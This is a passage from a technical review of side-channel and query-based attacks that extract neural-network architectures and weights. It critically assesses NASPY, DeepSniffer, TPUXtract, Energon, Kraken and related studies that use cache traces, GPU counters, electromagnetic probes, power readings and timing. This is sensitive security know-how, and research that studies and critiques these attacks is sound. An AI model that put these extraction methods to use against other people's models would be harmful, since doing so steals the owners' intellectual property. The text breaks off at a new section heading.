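The "Average" column in the paper's table lists 0.032 for the recurrent model and 0.113 for the transformer, but these are the validation figures. The transformer's three test results average 0.12. The error makes little difference, and for the recurrent model it makes the attack look less accurate than it was. The recurrent model clearly did better in all three groups. The differences between the search methods mean much less, because each group had only ten networks and the paper gives no measure of spread.

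An OER of 0.03 is harder to interpret because Lou and colleagues do not state whether they calculated it before or after merging the split operations. They explain that most errors were added or missing events, which disturb the channel counts. This suggests that they calculated it before merging, in which case large convolutions dominate the score. For example, a separable convolution with 64 channels contributes 64 small multiplications and one for the final mixing step, so with a skip connection after it there are 66 operations, leaving the pause labels aside. If the model misses the skip connection, the OER is 1/66, or 1.5 per cent. After merging, there are only two operations, so the same mistake gives an OER of 50 per cent.

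The claim that the attacker knows nothing except that NAS produced the target also needs qualifying. The training networks share their cell structure and operations with DARTS, and GDAS and TE-NAS can search the same kind of cell. The 30 test networks therefore combined familiar operations in new ways. That is a reasonable test of an attack on a victim who used a popular public search space, but it provides little evidence about a private one with unfamiliar operations. Lou and colleagues did not try NASPY on ProxylessNAS-CPU, and no one appears to have tried the rule-based attack on a DARTS cell, so the two methods have not been tested on the same victim.

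Real recordings contain interference from other programs. Lou and colleagues prepared for this by blanking out random blocks of the training recordings, a technique from speech recognition. With 30 per cent random noise in the test recordings, the OER was 0.115 for the recurrent model and 0.208 for the transformer. The recurrent model still did better, but its error rate was more than three times its rate without noise. The paper does not define what the 30 per cent is a percentage of, so this noise level is hard to compare with the interference on a busy cloud server.

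### Layer settings: measured, derived and guessed

An attacker also needs each layer's settings, which the paper calls hyper-parameters. Some of these come from the recording and others from assumptions about how people design networks.

| Setting | How the attacker gets it | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter width and dilation | From the predicted label | Up to 98% |
| Number of channels | By counting the parts of a convolution | Somewhat lower |
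| Neurons in a fully connected layer | From the length of the event pattern | 97.54% |
| Padding | By a rule based on filter width | Same as filter width |
| Stride | By a rule based on cell type | Up to 100% |
| Pooling size | By guessing a common value, 3 or 5 | None |

The summary figures do not quite agree. The introduction reports more than 98 per cent accuracy, while the results report up to 98 per cent for convolutions. The same passage treats the 3.2 per cent error for operations as the overall error.

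Padding is the border of zeros around a feature map. Lou and colleagues assume that designers choose padding to keep the map's size constant, and therefore set it to half the filter width, rounded down. This works for ordinary filters, but a 3×3 filter with a dilation of 2 spans five positions and needs a border of 2, where the rule gives 1. The correct formula for filter width R and dilation d is d(R − 1)/2, which an attacker who has recovered both numbers can apply. Nobody measured the padding, though the assumption that it keeps the map's size constant is sound for these search spaces.

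Stride has a similar problem. The rule assigns a stride of 1 to every operation in a normal cell and 2 to every operation in a reduction cell, which the attacker recognises because the number of channels doubles. This rule cannot be right for one of the victims listed in the paper. In that network's reduction cell, the second node adds a convolution of one cell input to a convolution of the first node's output. The first node has already halved the width of the feature map, so if every operation had a stride of 2, the second node would be adding a map of half the original width to one of a quarter, and the addition would fail. Three of the cell's eight operations take their input from another node and must have a stride of 1. The reported 100 per cent therefore looks like the accuracy of recognising cell types, and an attacker also needs the connections to get every stride right.

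Pooling size has to be guessed, because changing it barely alters the recording. The experiment could not test the guess, since every pooling operation in the list was 3×3. Lou and colleagues also seem to leave open whether a layer takes the average or the maximum, since their method has a single label for pooling and their printed reconstruction marks the layers only as "3x3 pool".

The attacker finds the network's skeleton, the number and order of its cells, from the longer pauses between cells. Lou and colleagues call this step intuitive and give no error rate for it. A missed boundary would affect everything after it, because the attacker uses the boundaries to assign operations to nodes.

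### Recovering the connections

For accuracy extraction, the attacker can choose the connections at random, which reduced accuracy only slightly in one training test. For fidelity extraction, the attacker finds the connections by matching the addresses each layer reads from with the addresses earlier layers wrote to.

In an example from Lou and colleagues, the first node of a cell reads the addresses of the two cell inputs and writes its result to a new address. The second node reads that address and the address of one input, so it must take its data from the first node and that input. The attacker can recover the whole graph by continuing this way. Programs reuse memory, so the attacker has to match each read to the most recent write at that address. In the example, one address holds a temporary result while the first node runs and later holds the fourth node's finished output.

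The paper reports that this recovered the connections of six networks with 100 per cent precision. The six are one GDAS network and five variants with the same operations but new random connections, so they are less varied than six unrelated networks would be. Still, the rule is close to certain to work if the attacker has a complete and accurate list of addresses, though it is unclear where that list came from.

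### Whether anyone tapped a memory bus

Lou and colleagues write in their background section that they use bus snooping, but in the results they write only that a trace "can be obtained" with bus snooping tools such as HMTT. They list software versions in describing their test equipment, but no recording board. Lou (2024), in *Towards Security Analysis and Design of Confidential Computing Systems*, repeats the experiment with the same addresses and adds nothing about how the researchers collected them.

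The addresses look like the virtual addresses that Linux gives to a running program, not the physical addresses that a bus recorder would capture. They start with 7feb in hexadecimal, which is typical of such virtual addresses. Physical addresses refer to locations in the memory chips, so addresses this high would require a machine with about 140 terabytes of memory.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2011) explain in *HMTT* that traces collected by hardware usually lack virtual addresses, and they built their system to supply them. According to *HMTT Design*, a board in a memory slot records the bus traffic while a module in the same machine's operating system records how virtual addresses map to physical ones. Lou and colleagues could have used such a module, but an attacker who can install one already controls the victim's operating system, which is far more access than a probe on the bus provides.

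The spacing is stronger evidence. The addresses of successive node outputs are only 64 to 192 bytes apart, but the smallest stack of feature maps in the NAS-Bench-201 layout, with 64 channels of 8×8 four-byte numbers, takes up 16,384 bytes. All four node outputs must be in memory at once because the last step of the cell joins them, so they cannot fit at that spacing. The addresses would make more sense for small bookkeeping objects or for tiny arrays in a trial run, and software inside the victim program could have printed the addresses of either.

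The length of the trace supports the same conclusion. What the appendix calls the raw trace of a whole cell has only 35 entries. Processors normally exchange data with memory in lines of 64 bytes, so reading even the smallest stack once would take 256 transfers. The 35 entries also show no sign of the weights, which the processor must fetch as well. A real bus trace can also omit data that the network uses, because data that stay in the processor's cache never cross the bus. An intermediate result of a few tens of thousands of bytes could easily stay there, and the connection it represents would then be missing from the trace.

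The printed example does not seem to come from the six-network test. Its connections match none of the 12 cells that the paper lists for those networks, even after swapping the two inputs, so it may be an illustration from another network. The researchers may still have used a bus recorder, but the published evidence shows only that address matching works on a clean list. The paper does not test how well it would work on a noisy recording from a memory bus.

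### Other targets and later attacks

Lou and colleagues expect NASPY to work on searched networks without cells, because it predicts operations rather than cells. But its methods for reconstructing the skeleton and strides depend on cells, so an attacker would need to replace those steps. The researchers also recorded one recurrent cell, a design for processing sequences, from a DARTS search. The searched part of this cell consists only of activation functions, which do not call the matrix library, so the researchers monitored a mathematical library instead. Each cluster of events corresponded to one node, in order. They left training a model for such cells to future work.

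No extraction attack designed for searched networks, or tested mainly on them, has come to light from 2023 to 2026. Learned attacks on conventional networks continued. *DeepTheft* (2023) describes models trained on 50,000 energy recordings from 10,000 architectures, about as many as NASPY used, but these belonged to "prevalent model families". *InferNet* (2023) treats recovery as a choice among a fixed set of candidates, which would not include a newly searched design. In 2024, Lou still described the work of Hong and colleagues as the only other attack on NAS models, repeating wording from the 2022 paper.

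## Physical and performance measurements on GPUs and accelerators

The attacks by Hong et al. and Lou et al. both recorded cache activity on an ordinary processor. Most large networks run on GPUs or on accelerators (chips built for neural networks), where the multiplications don't pass through that cache. Researchers have also learned about networks running on these chips from memory traffic, performance counters, electromagnetic emissions, power use and temperature.

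These attacks vary widely in how much of the architecture they recover. In recognition, the attacker picks the victim's architecture from a list of known ones. In layer-sequence recovery, the attacker works out the order of the layers but not how they connect. In full recovery, the attacker reconstructs an unfamiliar design, including its connections and sizes. Stealing a newly searched architecture requires full recovery because the design is not on any list of known architectures.

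An attacker can recognize networks with high accuracy and still gain little information. Picking one network out of 15 takes about 4 bits and picking one out of 36 takes about 5, whereas identifying one design in the DARTS search space takes about 60.

### Memory traffic

A GPU runs a network as a series of kernels, short programs that each do part of the work. One convolution can become more than ten kernels, and Nvidia's library chooses at run time among seven ways of computing it. A typical network needs between 65 and 1,500 kernels, so an attacker cannot find the layers just by counting kernels.

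These figures come from *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, the preprint in which Xing Hu and colleagues introduced an attack now better known as DeepSniffer. The attacker has physical access and records the addresses, volumes and times of traffic on the GPU's memory bus and on the link between CPU and GPU. For each kernel, the attacker calculates six numbers, including its duration, the amounts of data it reads and writes, and the distance in the sequence to the earlier kernel that wrote its input.

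Many kernels look alike by these measures. Using them alone, Hu and colleagues misidentified about 30 per cent of kernels. They reduced the error with a recurrent network and CTC decoding, the combination that NASPY later used. The recurrent network learns which layers tend to follow which. For example, a fully connected layer rarely comes straight after a convolution, because two linear steps in a row achieve little. Using this context cut the error rate on networks with branches or shortcuts from about 0.5 to 0.104.

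The researchers generated 8,500 random networks, trained the attack on 80 per cent of them and then tested it on published designs. Their layer error rate is the same measure as the OER.

| Network | Layer error rate |
|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.017 |
| VGG-16 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.068 |
| Inception | 0.117 |
| NASNet-large | 0.132 |

The model recovered the layer sequence of NASNet-large, a searched architecture absent from its training data, with about one error for every eight layers. The sequence is coarse, however, because the model has only seven labels (convolution, fully connected, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling, addition and concatenation) and no separate one for the separable convolutions in NASNet's cells. Even a sequence with no errors would omit much of what Lou and colleagues set out to recover.

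Hu and colleagues find the connections by matching addresses, as NASPY later did, so they miss any data that stay in the GPU's cache. In their measurements, more than 98 per cent of the reads by addition layers crossed the bus, but only somewhat over 50 per cent of those by concatenation layers did. That may still be enough, because a feature map occupies many addresses and a single visible read can reveal the connection.

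Hu and colleagues demonstrated the whole process on one network, ResNet-18. The recovered sequence lacked one batch normalisation and had one extra ReLU. The layer sizes were ambiguous because the attacker knows how many numbers a layer writes but not how they divide into channels and positions. An output of 200,704 numbers could be 64 channels of 56×56 or 256 channels of 28×28. Hu and colleagues narrowed the choice by assuming filter widths and strides, but still ended with several candidates from the ResNet family. They report no connections or sizes for NASNet-large.

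The researchers also imitated a bus recording rather than tapping a bus. They ran the networks on an Nvidia K40 GPU and collected data with Nvidia's profiler, a tool for tuning software. They say this data included a trace of memory requests. But *EZClone* (O’Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) describes the same profiler's output as calls, durations, memory allocations and copies, and system readings, which would not include the address of every read. Recovering the layer sequence requires only totals for each kernel, so that result is better supported than the recovered connections. It also held up fairly well when the researchers added noise to the read and write volumes. With 30 per cent noise, the error rate on the validation networks rose from about 0.08 to 0.16.

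### Performance counters

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues use the profiler itself to carry out the attack. They use only its totals, such as how many times each type of kernel ran and how long it took overall, and ignore the order in which the kernels ran. Three of these totals were enough to identify the 36 image networks in PyTorch's standard collection with 100 per cent accuracy. They also tested pruned networks, from which the owner has removed the least important weights, and compared two Nvidia GPUs, the Tesla T4 and the Quadro RTX 8000.

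The profiler normally requires administrator rights. O’Brien Weiss and colleagues consider a customer who licenses a program and runs it on their own machine, where they have those rights but cannot read the model. A tenant on a shared server usually could not use the profiler.

This method recognizes known networks, and totals alone could not easily support more. The four-node cell from the opening section contains two 3×3 convolutions, a 1×1 convolution, a pooling, a skip connection and one deleted edge. These six options can be arranged on the cell's six edges in 360 ways. All 360 cells would produce nearly the same totals, because rearranging the operations barely changes the amount of work. The 36 PyTorch networks differ from one another far more than these cells do.

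The same paper describes a more powerful method that would work on unfamiliar designs. The attacker replaces the victim's copy of PyTorch with one that secretly records every operation, then converts the record into code for the architecture. However, this method relies on software tampering rather than a side channel, and it requires control of the victim's machine.

### Electromagnetic emissions

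An antenna or probe near a running chip picks up radiation that varies with what the chip is computing. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) placed a probe above the chip of a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for embedded devices. They recorded the radiation while it ran 15 well-known networks, including the searched network NASNetMobile. For each architecture they made eight versions with different random weights, using five to train and validate a classifier and three to test it. The classifier identified the right architecture in 99 per cent of 900 test recordings, and an attacker would need only one recording.

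The researchers could even tell some of the networks apart by eye. NASNetMobile and EfficientNet-B4 took about the same time to run, but NASNetMobile's signal kept dropping almost to zero.

The attacker already had recordings of NASNetMobile, so the experiment shows recognition of a known architecture, not theft of an unknown one produced by NAS. Horváth and colleagues acknowledge that the attack fails on an architecture outside the list unless the attacker adds it. Conditions also favoured the attacker. The GPU ran at only 76 MHz, the recorder received an electrical signal just before each run, and the training and test recordings came from the same device.

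They suggest that an attacker could go further by running only the first layer of a network on their own device, then the first two, and so on, until each layer's part of the recording becomes visible. They tried this on a network of three fully connected layers and could mark where each layer and activation ended.

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) used a similar layer-by-layer approach in *TPUXtract* to attack Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices whose internal design Google does not publish. They removed the fan and heat sink, scanned the chip's surface in a 10×10 grid and concluded from the strongest signal that it runs at 500 MHz. At that speed, a 64×64 grid of multipliers, which they assume the chip has, would complete about 4.1 trillion operations a second if each multiplier did one multiplication and one addition per cycle. This is close to the advertised 4 trillion.

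Earlier learning-based attacks train on a large set of examples in advance. Kurian and colleagues point out that a layer's signal also depends on the layers before it, so the number of examples needed grows rapidly with depth. Their attacker instead builds the examples during the attack, running candidate layers on the device and comparing the recordings with the matching part of the victim's recording. The attacker keeps the best match and moves on to the next layer. If each layer had 1,000 possible settings, a ten-layer network would have 10^30 combinations, but an attacker working one layer at a time would need only 10,000 comparisons.

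The attack by Kurian and colleagues recovers layer types, the size and number of filters, strides, padding, activation functions, and the additions and concatenations that join branches. They report 99.91 per cent accuracy in tests that included MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50. If that is the accuracy per layer and errors are independent, the attack would recover every layer of a 100-layer network correctly about 91 per cent of the time.

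Of the physical measurements discussed here, this method comes closest to full recovery of an unseen architecture. The three test networks are published designs, but the method does not identify them by choosing from a list of whole networks. A test on a freshly searched cell would be more convincing, because such a cell can be wired far more irregularly than ResNet-50.

Kurian and colleagues also assume that the attacker has physical access to the device, can load other models onto it, and can set the victim model's weights to zero. Someone who can overwrite a stored model's weights may have easier ways to learn its architecture than taking physical measurements of the chip. NC State, the researchers' university, says they disclosed the vulnerability to Google.

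Kurian and colleagues' claim to have made the first attack on networks with branches is too broad. Hu and colleagues had already reconstructed the shortcuts of ResNet-18, at least in emulation, and Hong and colleagues had reconstructed those of ProxylessNAS-CPU. Kurian and colleagues also list among earlier attacks a magnetic study by Maia and colleagues, *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?*, which covered four Nvidia desktop GPUs. They report that it recovered the network's layer structure and activation functions, but recovered detailed settings only for convolution layers.

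### Power and temperature

On many GPU servers, an ordinary user can read the GPU's power draw and temperature. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used these readings to identify transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. A transformer consists of repeated layers, each with several attention heads that compare parts of the input with one another. In the models they studied for translation and similar tasks, encoder layers read the input and decoder layers generate the output one word at a time.

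The attacker in this study needs neither physical access nor administrator rights. Cloud companies can divide one GPU among several customers with Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) technology, which gives each customer separate memory and computing units. But the power and temperature sensors still measure the whole chip, so one customer's readings also reflect the other customers' work.

Chaudhuri and colleagues took about seven readings a second for two minutes while a model ran repeatedly on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU. They collected 100 such traces for each model, trained a classifier on 80 per cent of them and tested it on the rest.

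The first experiment used nine transformers built with different numbers of layers and heads. The classifier always identified the right number of heads. Among the networks with 16 heads, it identified the right number of layers 96.25 per cent of the time. For eight published language models from four families, it identified the family with an average accuracy of 89 per cent. The average for eight published vision models was 84.75 per cent.

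The paper also reports 100 per cent accuracy for the number of layers or heads once the family is known. This was easier than it sounds because it only required telling a few known models apart. The four T5 models in the study had 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads. Of the two Meta language models, one had twice as many layers as the other, so a random guess would be right half the time.

The classifier was trained and tested on the same models, so these results show only that it can recognize architectures it has already seen. If a victim ran a transformer with a combination missing from the training set, such as 20 layers and 10 heads, the classifier would have to assign it to one of the combinations in that set. Power readings vary with model size, so an attacker might be able to estimate the depth of an unfamiliar transformer, but its other dimensions and any unusual connections would remain unknown.

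This attacker has worse prospects against most searched networks. In a preliminary test on a laptop GPU, Chaudhuri and colleagues found that power rose in steps while a small transformer ran, to 6 watts during the encoder and 20 watts during the decoder. A convolutional network held steady at about 27.5 watts, and they saw no distinctive pattern across its layers, so they chose transformers as their target. The networks that Hong and colleagues and Lou and colleagues reconstructed were convolutional.

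It is also unclear what the steps represent. Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute them to the decoder's input, which grows with every word it generates, but they also report that deeper models produce more steps. If both are true, a long answer from a shallow model could resemble a short answer from a deep one. The classifier would then need training on outputs of many lengths.

When the researchers reported the leak to Nvidia, the company replied that operators should turn these readings off for more security-sensitive uses, including MIG.

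### Why weights are harder to recover

The studies so far concern architectures. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, go after the weights, and they assume that the attacker has already identified the architecture. (Peter Horvath also led the Jetson Nano study.)

Some attacks recover a network's weights with correlation power analysis, a technique from attacks on encryption. The attacker feeds the network thousands of known inputs. For each input and each possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how many bits will flip when the chip stores a result. Flipping more bits takes more energy, so the value whose predictions best match the measured signal is probably right.

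A GPU makes this difficult because it does many calculations at once. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps. *BarraCUDA* (2023), an earlier attack by several of the same researchers, modelled the energy of a single thread, so the activity of the others acted as noise. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues instead add up the predicted bit flips for all the results in a warp that depend on the same weight:

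P = Σᵢ HD(sᵢ, sᵢ′)

Here sᵢ is the old running sum for input i, sᵢ′ is the new one, and HD counts the bits in which they differ. In the experiment, each weight was multiplied by 16 inputs at the same moment, so the sum had 16 terms. A convolution also applies the same weight at many positions in the image, so combining two or three of those moments could strengthen the signal further.

The close-range test used a probe held at the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano to attack a two-layer convolutional network. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer. The paper gives the average number of recordings needed as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, both well below the millions that *BarraCUDA* needed. In one example that combined three moments, about 10,000 recordings were enough.

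The attacker also had to choose the inputs. Four weights normally affect each result, so the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero to isolate one weight. An attacker can do this in the first layer but cannot directly set the inputs to later layers, which are the outputs of earlier ones.

For the long-range test, the researchers put an antenna 25 or 100 centimetres from an RTX 4090 desktop GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. At 100 centimetres, with a sheet of glass in between, they tried to find the eighth weight in each of three matrices, assuming they already knew the first seven. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The experiment shows that information about individual weights can reach an antenna a metre away, but the researchers call the attack a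 proof of concept and say that exploiting the leak is not yet practical.

The long-range recordings also showed how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model had generated, because each token requires another pass through the network. The token count reveals how somebody is using the model, not its architecture.

Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Kraken*, studied what it would take to recover a complete trained network in this way. Even in a noise-free simulation, recovering the exact weights of simple networks could take more than 150,000 recordings, while breaking AES, a standard encryption method, took fewer than ten.

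One cause is rounding. Many networks use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced further apart as they get larger. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring numbers are about 0.008 apart. If the running sum is 8 and the next weight contributes 0.001 or 0.003, the result rounds to 8. The attacker sees the same signal in both cases and cannot tell which weight is correct.

The other cause is that a network discards information as data pass through its layers. A classifier turns many different images into a few scores, so the data in its deeper layers vary less from one input to the next. Correlation power analysis depends on that variation. Qaiss and colleagues increased it in the deeper layers by using the kind of inputs the network was designed for instead of random ones.

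An attacker who only wants a network that works about as well needs far fewer recordings, but the number grows exponentially with depth. Without noise, the attack needed 5,000 recordings for an eight-layer network and 20,000 for the 11-layer VGG-11, but it failed on the deeper ResNet-18. A small amount of noise could multiply these numbers by a hundred. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than 10 million recordings.

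*Kraken* needed at most a few hundred thousand real recordings for a first layer, which seems to conflict with that last figure, but the two attacks faced different tasks. The network in *Kraken* used 8-bit whole numbers, which avoid the rounding problem and leave only 256 candidates for each weight, and its attacker could silence three inputs out of four. Together, the results suggest that a determined attacker can recover the first layer of a small network in a laboratory, but that this technique cannot yet recover whole networks.

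None of these difficulties protects the architecture. An attacker recovering an architecture only has to tell one operation from another, and those differences are much larger than the ones between runs of the same operation on different data, which the attacker must detect to recover a weight. Slower sampling can therefore be enough. Chaudhuri and colleagues told transformers apart with seven readings a second, while the oscilloscope in the close-range test in *Kraken* took 20 billion samples a second.

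### Busy servers and optimised software

Most of these experiments ran one network on one chip, often one input at a time. A commercial server usually processes inputs in batches and merges operations to save time, and it may run several jobs at once.

Batching lengthens the signal but doesn't change the order of the layers. In DeepSniffer, it multiplies the volume of data that each layer produces, so the attacker must divide by the batch size before calculating layer sizes. The size of the copy from CPU to GPU can reveal the batch size. A 224×224 colour image takes up 602,112 bytes at four bytes per value, so a copy eight times as large points to a batch of eight. In *Kraken*, larger batches made each pass longer, though not in proportion to their size. The researchers could still detect the influence of a single weight with a batch of 128, but they had filled it with 128 copies of the same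 input. A real batch mixes requests from different people, which should make weights harder to recover but should matter much less for the architecture.

Operator fusion merges neighbouring layers, such as a convolution and the ReLU after it, into one kernel. The Jetson Nano study used Nvidia's TensorRT software, which can fuse layers and chooses the fastest version of each, and recognition still reached 99 per cent. Fusion does not prevent recognition if the attacker's example recordings come from models processed with the same software. DeepSniffer would have more trouble, because it works out layer sizes from the data that separate ReLU layers read and write, and that traffic disappears when a ReLU is fused into the convolution kernel. Hu and colleagues themselves suggest this kind of optimisation as a possible defence. The Edge TPU's compiler also makes undisclosed optimisations, but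 Kurian and colleagues still report almost perfect recovery, perhaps because the attacker can run candidate layers through the same compiler.

When Chaudhuri and colleagues ran a matrix multiplication alongside the victim, they identified the model family with an average accuracy of 89.25 per cent, about the same as without the parallel job. Accuracy within the Meta and T5 families fell from 100 per cent to 92 and 87 per cent respectively, although they claim in the abstract 100 per cent for both quiet and noisy conditions. They report only small further losses with three or four processes. They describe these jobs as running in separate MIG partitions, but the A40 does not support MIG, so it is unclear how they divided the chip.

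The measurements described here each come from a single chip. Many language models are too large for one GPU, so their operators split the layers, or slices of each layer, across several. A sensor on one GPU would register only that GPU's share of the work and the pauses while it waits for the others. That might be enough to recognise a familiar model, but to reconstruct a new one, an attacker would probably have to record every GPU and work out how the recordings fit together.

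## What outputs and response times alone reveal

The attacker with the least access is a paying customer, who sees only a service's answers and response times. Even these reveal some facts about the architecture.

### Predicting attributes from answers

Two networks trained for the same task may rank the same answer as most likely but assign different probabilities to the alternatives. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues used such differences to infer the design of a hidden network. They trained many networks of known design and recorded each one's outputs for the same queries. They then trained another network, which they call a metamodel, to predict a network's design from its outputs.

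The example networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Each had two to four convolution layers, followed by two to four fully connected layers and a final classifier. They also differed in activation function, filter width, and the use of max pooling and dropout (which switches off random neurons during training). These options give 288 architectures, or 18,144 combinations when training methods and data also vary. Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 of these combinations, discarded the least accurate networks, and added ensembles, which are groups of networks whose outputs are combined.

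The metamodel was trained on 5,000 of these classifiers and then predicted 12 attributes of 1,000 others. The attacker sends each classifier 100 images and gets ten probabilities for each image, so the metamodel's input is 1,000 numbers per classifier. Its average accuracy was 73.4 per cent, against 34.9 per cent for guessing. A second version, which also adjusts the images so that the outputs reveal more, reached 80.1 per cent. The table lists the percentage accuracy for the eight attributes that Oh and colleagues class as architectural. The other four concern training.

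| Attribute | Guessing | Ordinary images | Adjusted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 25.0 | 80.6 | 88.4 |
| Dropout | 50.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Max pooling | 50.0 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
| Filter width | 50.0 | 84.6 | 97.7 |
| Number of convolution layers | 33.3 | 67.1 | 80.3 |
| Number of fully connected layers | 33.3 | 77.3 | 80.2 |
| Number of parameters | 12.5 | 41.7 | 45.2 |
| Single network or ensemble | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.2 |

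The first six rows together identify one of the 288 architectures. If the errors were independent, the better metamodel would get all six right about 53 per cent of the time. That is impressive for 100 queries, but identifying one of 288 designs takes only about 8 bits, compared with about 60 for the DARTS search space. None of the attributes describes the connections, because every network in the study was a chain.

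The attack's accuracy depends heavily on how much detail the service returns. When the metamodel was given only the most likely digit for each ordinary image, its average accuracy fell to 39.5 per cent, barely better than guessing, because accurate classifiers nearly always agree on that digit. With only the least likely digit, accuracy was 54.4 per cent. An attacker who can send artificial images does better even when the service returns only the top label. Oh and colleagues constructed one image that networks with max pooling tend to label "1" and networks without it "0". This single query correctly identified whether a network used max pooling 94.8 per cent of the time.

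They also trained the metamodel on networks with two or three layers of each kind and tested it on networks with four. They left the layer counts out of the score because the training data had no examples with four. On the remaining attributes, the better version kept about 81 per cent of its usual advantage over guessing. An attacker facing a new search space would also lack training examples for every operation the metamodel's training data didn't include.

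Oh and colleagues thought training thousands of ImageNet networks would take too much computation, so they used 19 published ones from five families. With 100 queries, the metamodel predicted the correct family 90.4 per cent of the time.

### The figure of 40 GPU-days

Oh and colleagues spent 40 GPU-days training 10,000 example networks, at about five minutes each. An attacker needs to do this training only once and can then attack any number of similar digit classifiers with 100 queries each. In the NASPY paper, Lou and colleagues dismiss this approach partly because of the computation it requires, but in a footnote they misread the 40 GPU-days as the time needed to recover one seven-layer network with a simple chained structure.

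The mistake is older than NASPY. It appears in the introduction to *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018), although the paper's related work section describes the cost correctly.

Lou and colleagues are still right that the method has worked only on simple networks. The computation required would also rise steeply for larger ones, because each example network must be trained before its outputs are informative. NASPY needed 10,000 example networks as well, but a side-channel attacker can record traces from untrained networks, since a trace depends on the layers and hardly at all on the weights.

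### What answers cannot distinguish

Different architectures can compute the same function, and then no number of queries can distinguish them by their outputs. This happens even in the small NAS-Bench-201 cell with nodes A, B, C and D. If the search deletes the edge from A to B, B holds only zeros, and the edges from B to C and from B to D contribute nothing, whether each carries a skip connection, average pooling or another deletion. With three options on each of these two edges, nine different cells produce identical outputs. A side channel could distinguish some of them, because the processor still spends time pooling the zeros.

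The weights can produce the same ambiguity. A 3×3 convolution gives the same output as 3×3 average pooling, except possibly at the borders, if each output channel gives the nine positions in the matching input channel a weight of 1/9 and ignores the other channels. Training is unlikely to arrive at these weights, but an owner can deliberately choose weights like these, and some defences work this way.

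For certain networks, theory is kinder to the attacker. A network built from ReLU activations is made of straight pieces, and its slope changes wherever a neuron switches on or off. Take one neuron with one input:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 1)

The output is zero up to x = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who queries enough points will find both numbers. But 6 · ReLU(x − 0.5) is the same function, so the separate weights 2 and 3 remain unknown.

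Each neuron in a single hidden layer adds a bend to the output, so counting the bends gives the number of neurons, provided that no two bends coincide and every neuron affects the output. With two inputs, the bends become lines across the input plane. A first-layer neuron produces a straight line, while a later neuron's line can change direction where it crosses the line of a neuron in an earlier layer. In principle, an attacker can use this difference to sort the neurons into layers.

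Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, summarise studies, by Rolnick and Kording among others, that recover ReLU networks from queries. The attacker needs precise numerical outputs and must be able to change the input by tiny amounts. Carlini and colleagues say these methods fail on commercial language models partly because those models are far larger, accept only whole tokens, mostly use activations other than ReLU, and have shortcut connections, which searched cells often contain too.

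There is little theory for cases between these two. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* concludes that current frameworks cannot quantify the fundamental limits of extraction.

### One delay, many designs

Deeper networks usually take longer to run. Duddu and colleagues timed 100 networks, trained regression models to predict depth from running time, and tested them on three networks similar to VGG. The best model had a mean squared error of 3.8, so its typical error was about two layers.

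| True depth | Random forest | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| 11 | 10.15 | 10.02 |
| 13 | 12.8 | 12.6 |

Duddu and colleagues report predicting all three depths correctly, but they rounded every prediction up. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have made three of the six predictions wrong.

An attacker can learn little from the total response time about how a network spends that time. With the same number of input and output channels, a 3×3 convolution performs nine times as many multiplications as a 1×1 convolution. Suppose time is proportional to multiplications, a 3×3 layer takes 9 milliseconds and a 1×1 layer takes 1, and the attacker measures 20 milliseconds in total. The network could have two 3×3 layers and two 1×1 layers, one 3×3 layer and eleven 1×1 layers, or twenty 1×1 layers. These layers can be ordered to form 19 different chains, with depths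 of 4, 12 or 20. Branches, other operations and other channel counts would add many more possibilities.

Duddu and colleagues' measurements also include a network that ran faster than one with fewer layers. One of their VGG-19 variants took 0.551 seconds, and one of their VGG-16 variants took 0.597.

Duddu and colleagues also measured under conditions that no customer has, running the networks on their own machine and counting only the program's own processor time. A remote customer's measurement includes the network connection and any wait in a queue. They propose estimating these delays and subtracting them, but did not try it.

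The researchers used NAS to fill in the rest of the architecture. Their search fixed the depth and trained 50 designs to imitate the victim's answers. The best substitutes were 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the victims. They also had different filters and no max pooling, so this was accuracy extraction. It isn't clear how much knowing the depth helped, because the paper doesn't compare the results with a search that used a wrong depth.

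Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing the Invisible*, combined running times with the classes the network predicts. They profiled 27 published architectures and kept as candidates those whose range of running times included the victim's. This shortlist contained the right architecture for 133 of 135 test networks. Because the ranges overlap, the attacker then sends a few adversarial images, altered slightly to mislead a classifier. Different architectures tend to make different mistakes on these images. For each image, the attacker finds the candidate whose profile best matches the victim's five most probable classes, then chooses the candidate matched most often.

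The attack by Shukla and colleagues identified the architecture from among 27 candidates 88.8 per cent of the time with fewer than 20 queries, whereas guessing would succeed less than 4 per cent of the time. They sent the queries through a web interface they had set up themselves, and the attacker had profiled every candidate beforehand. One candidate, MNASNet, is a searched design, but the attack can recognise it only because it was among those profiled.

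### The width of commercial language models

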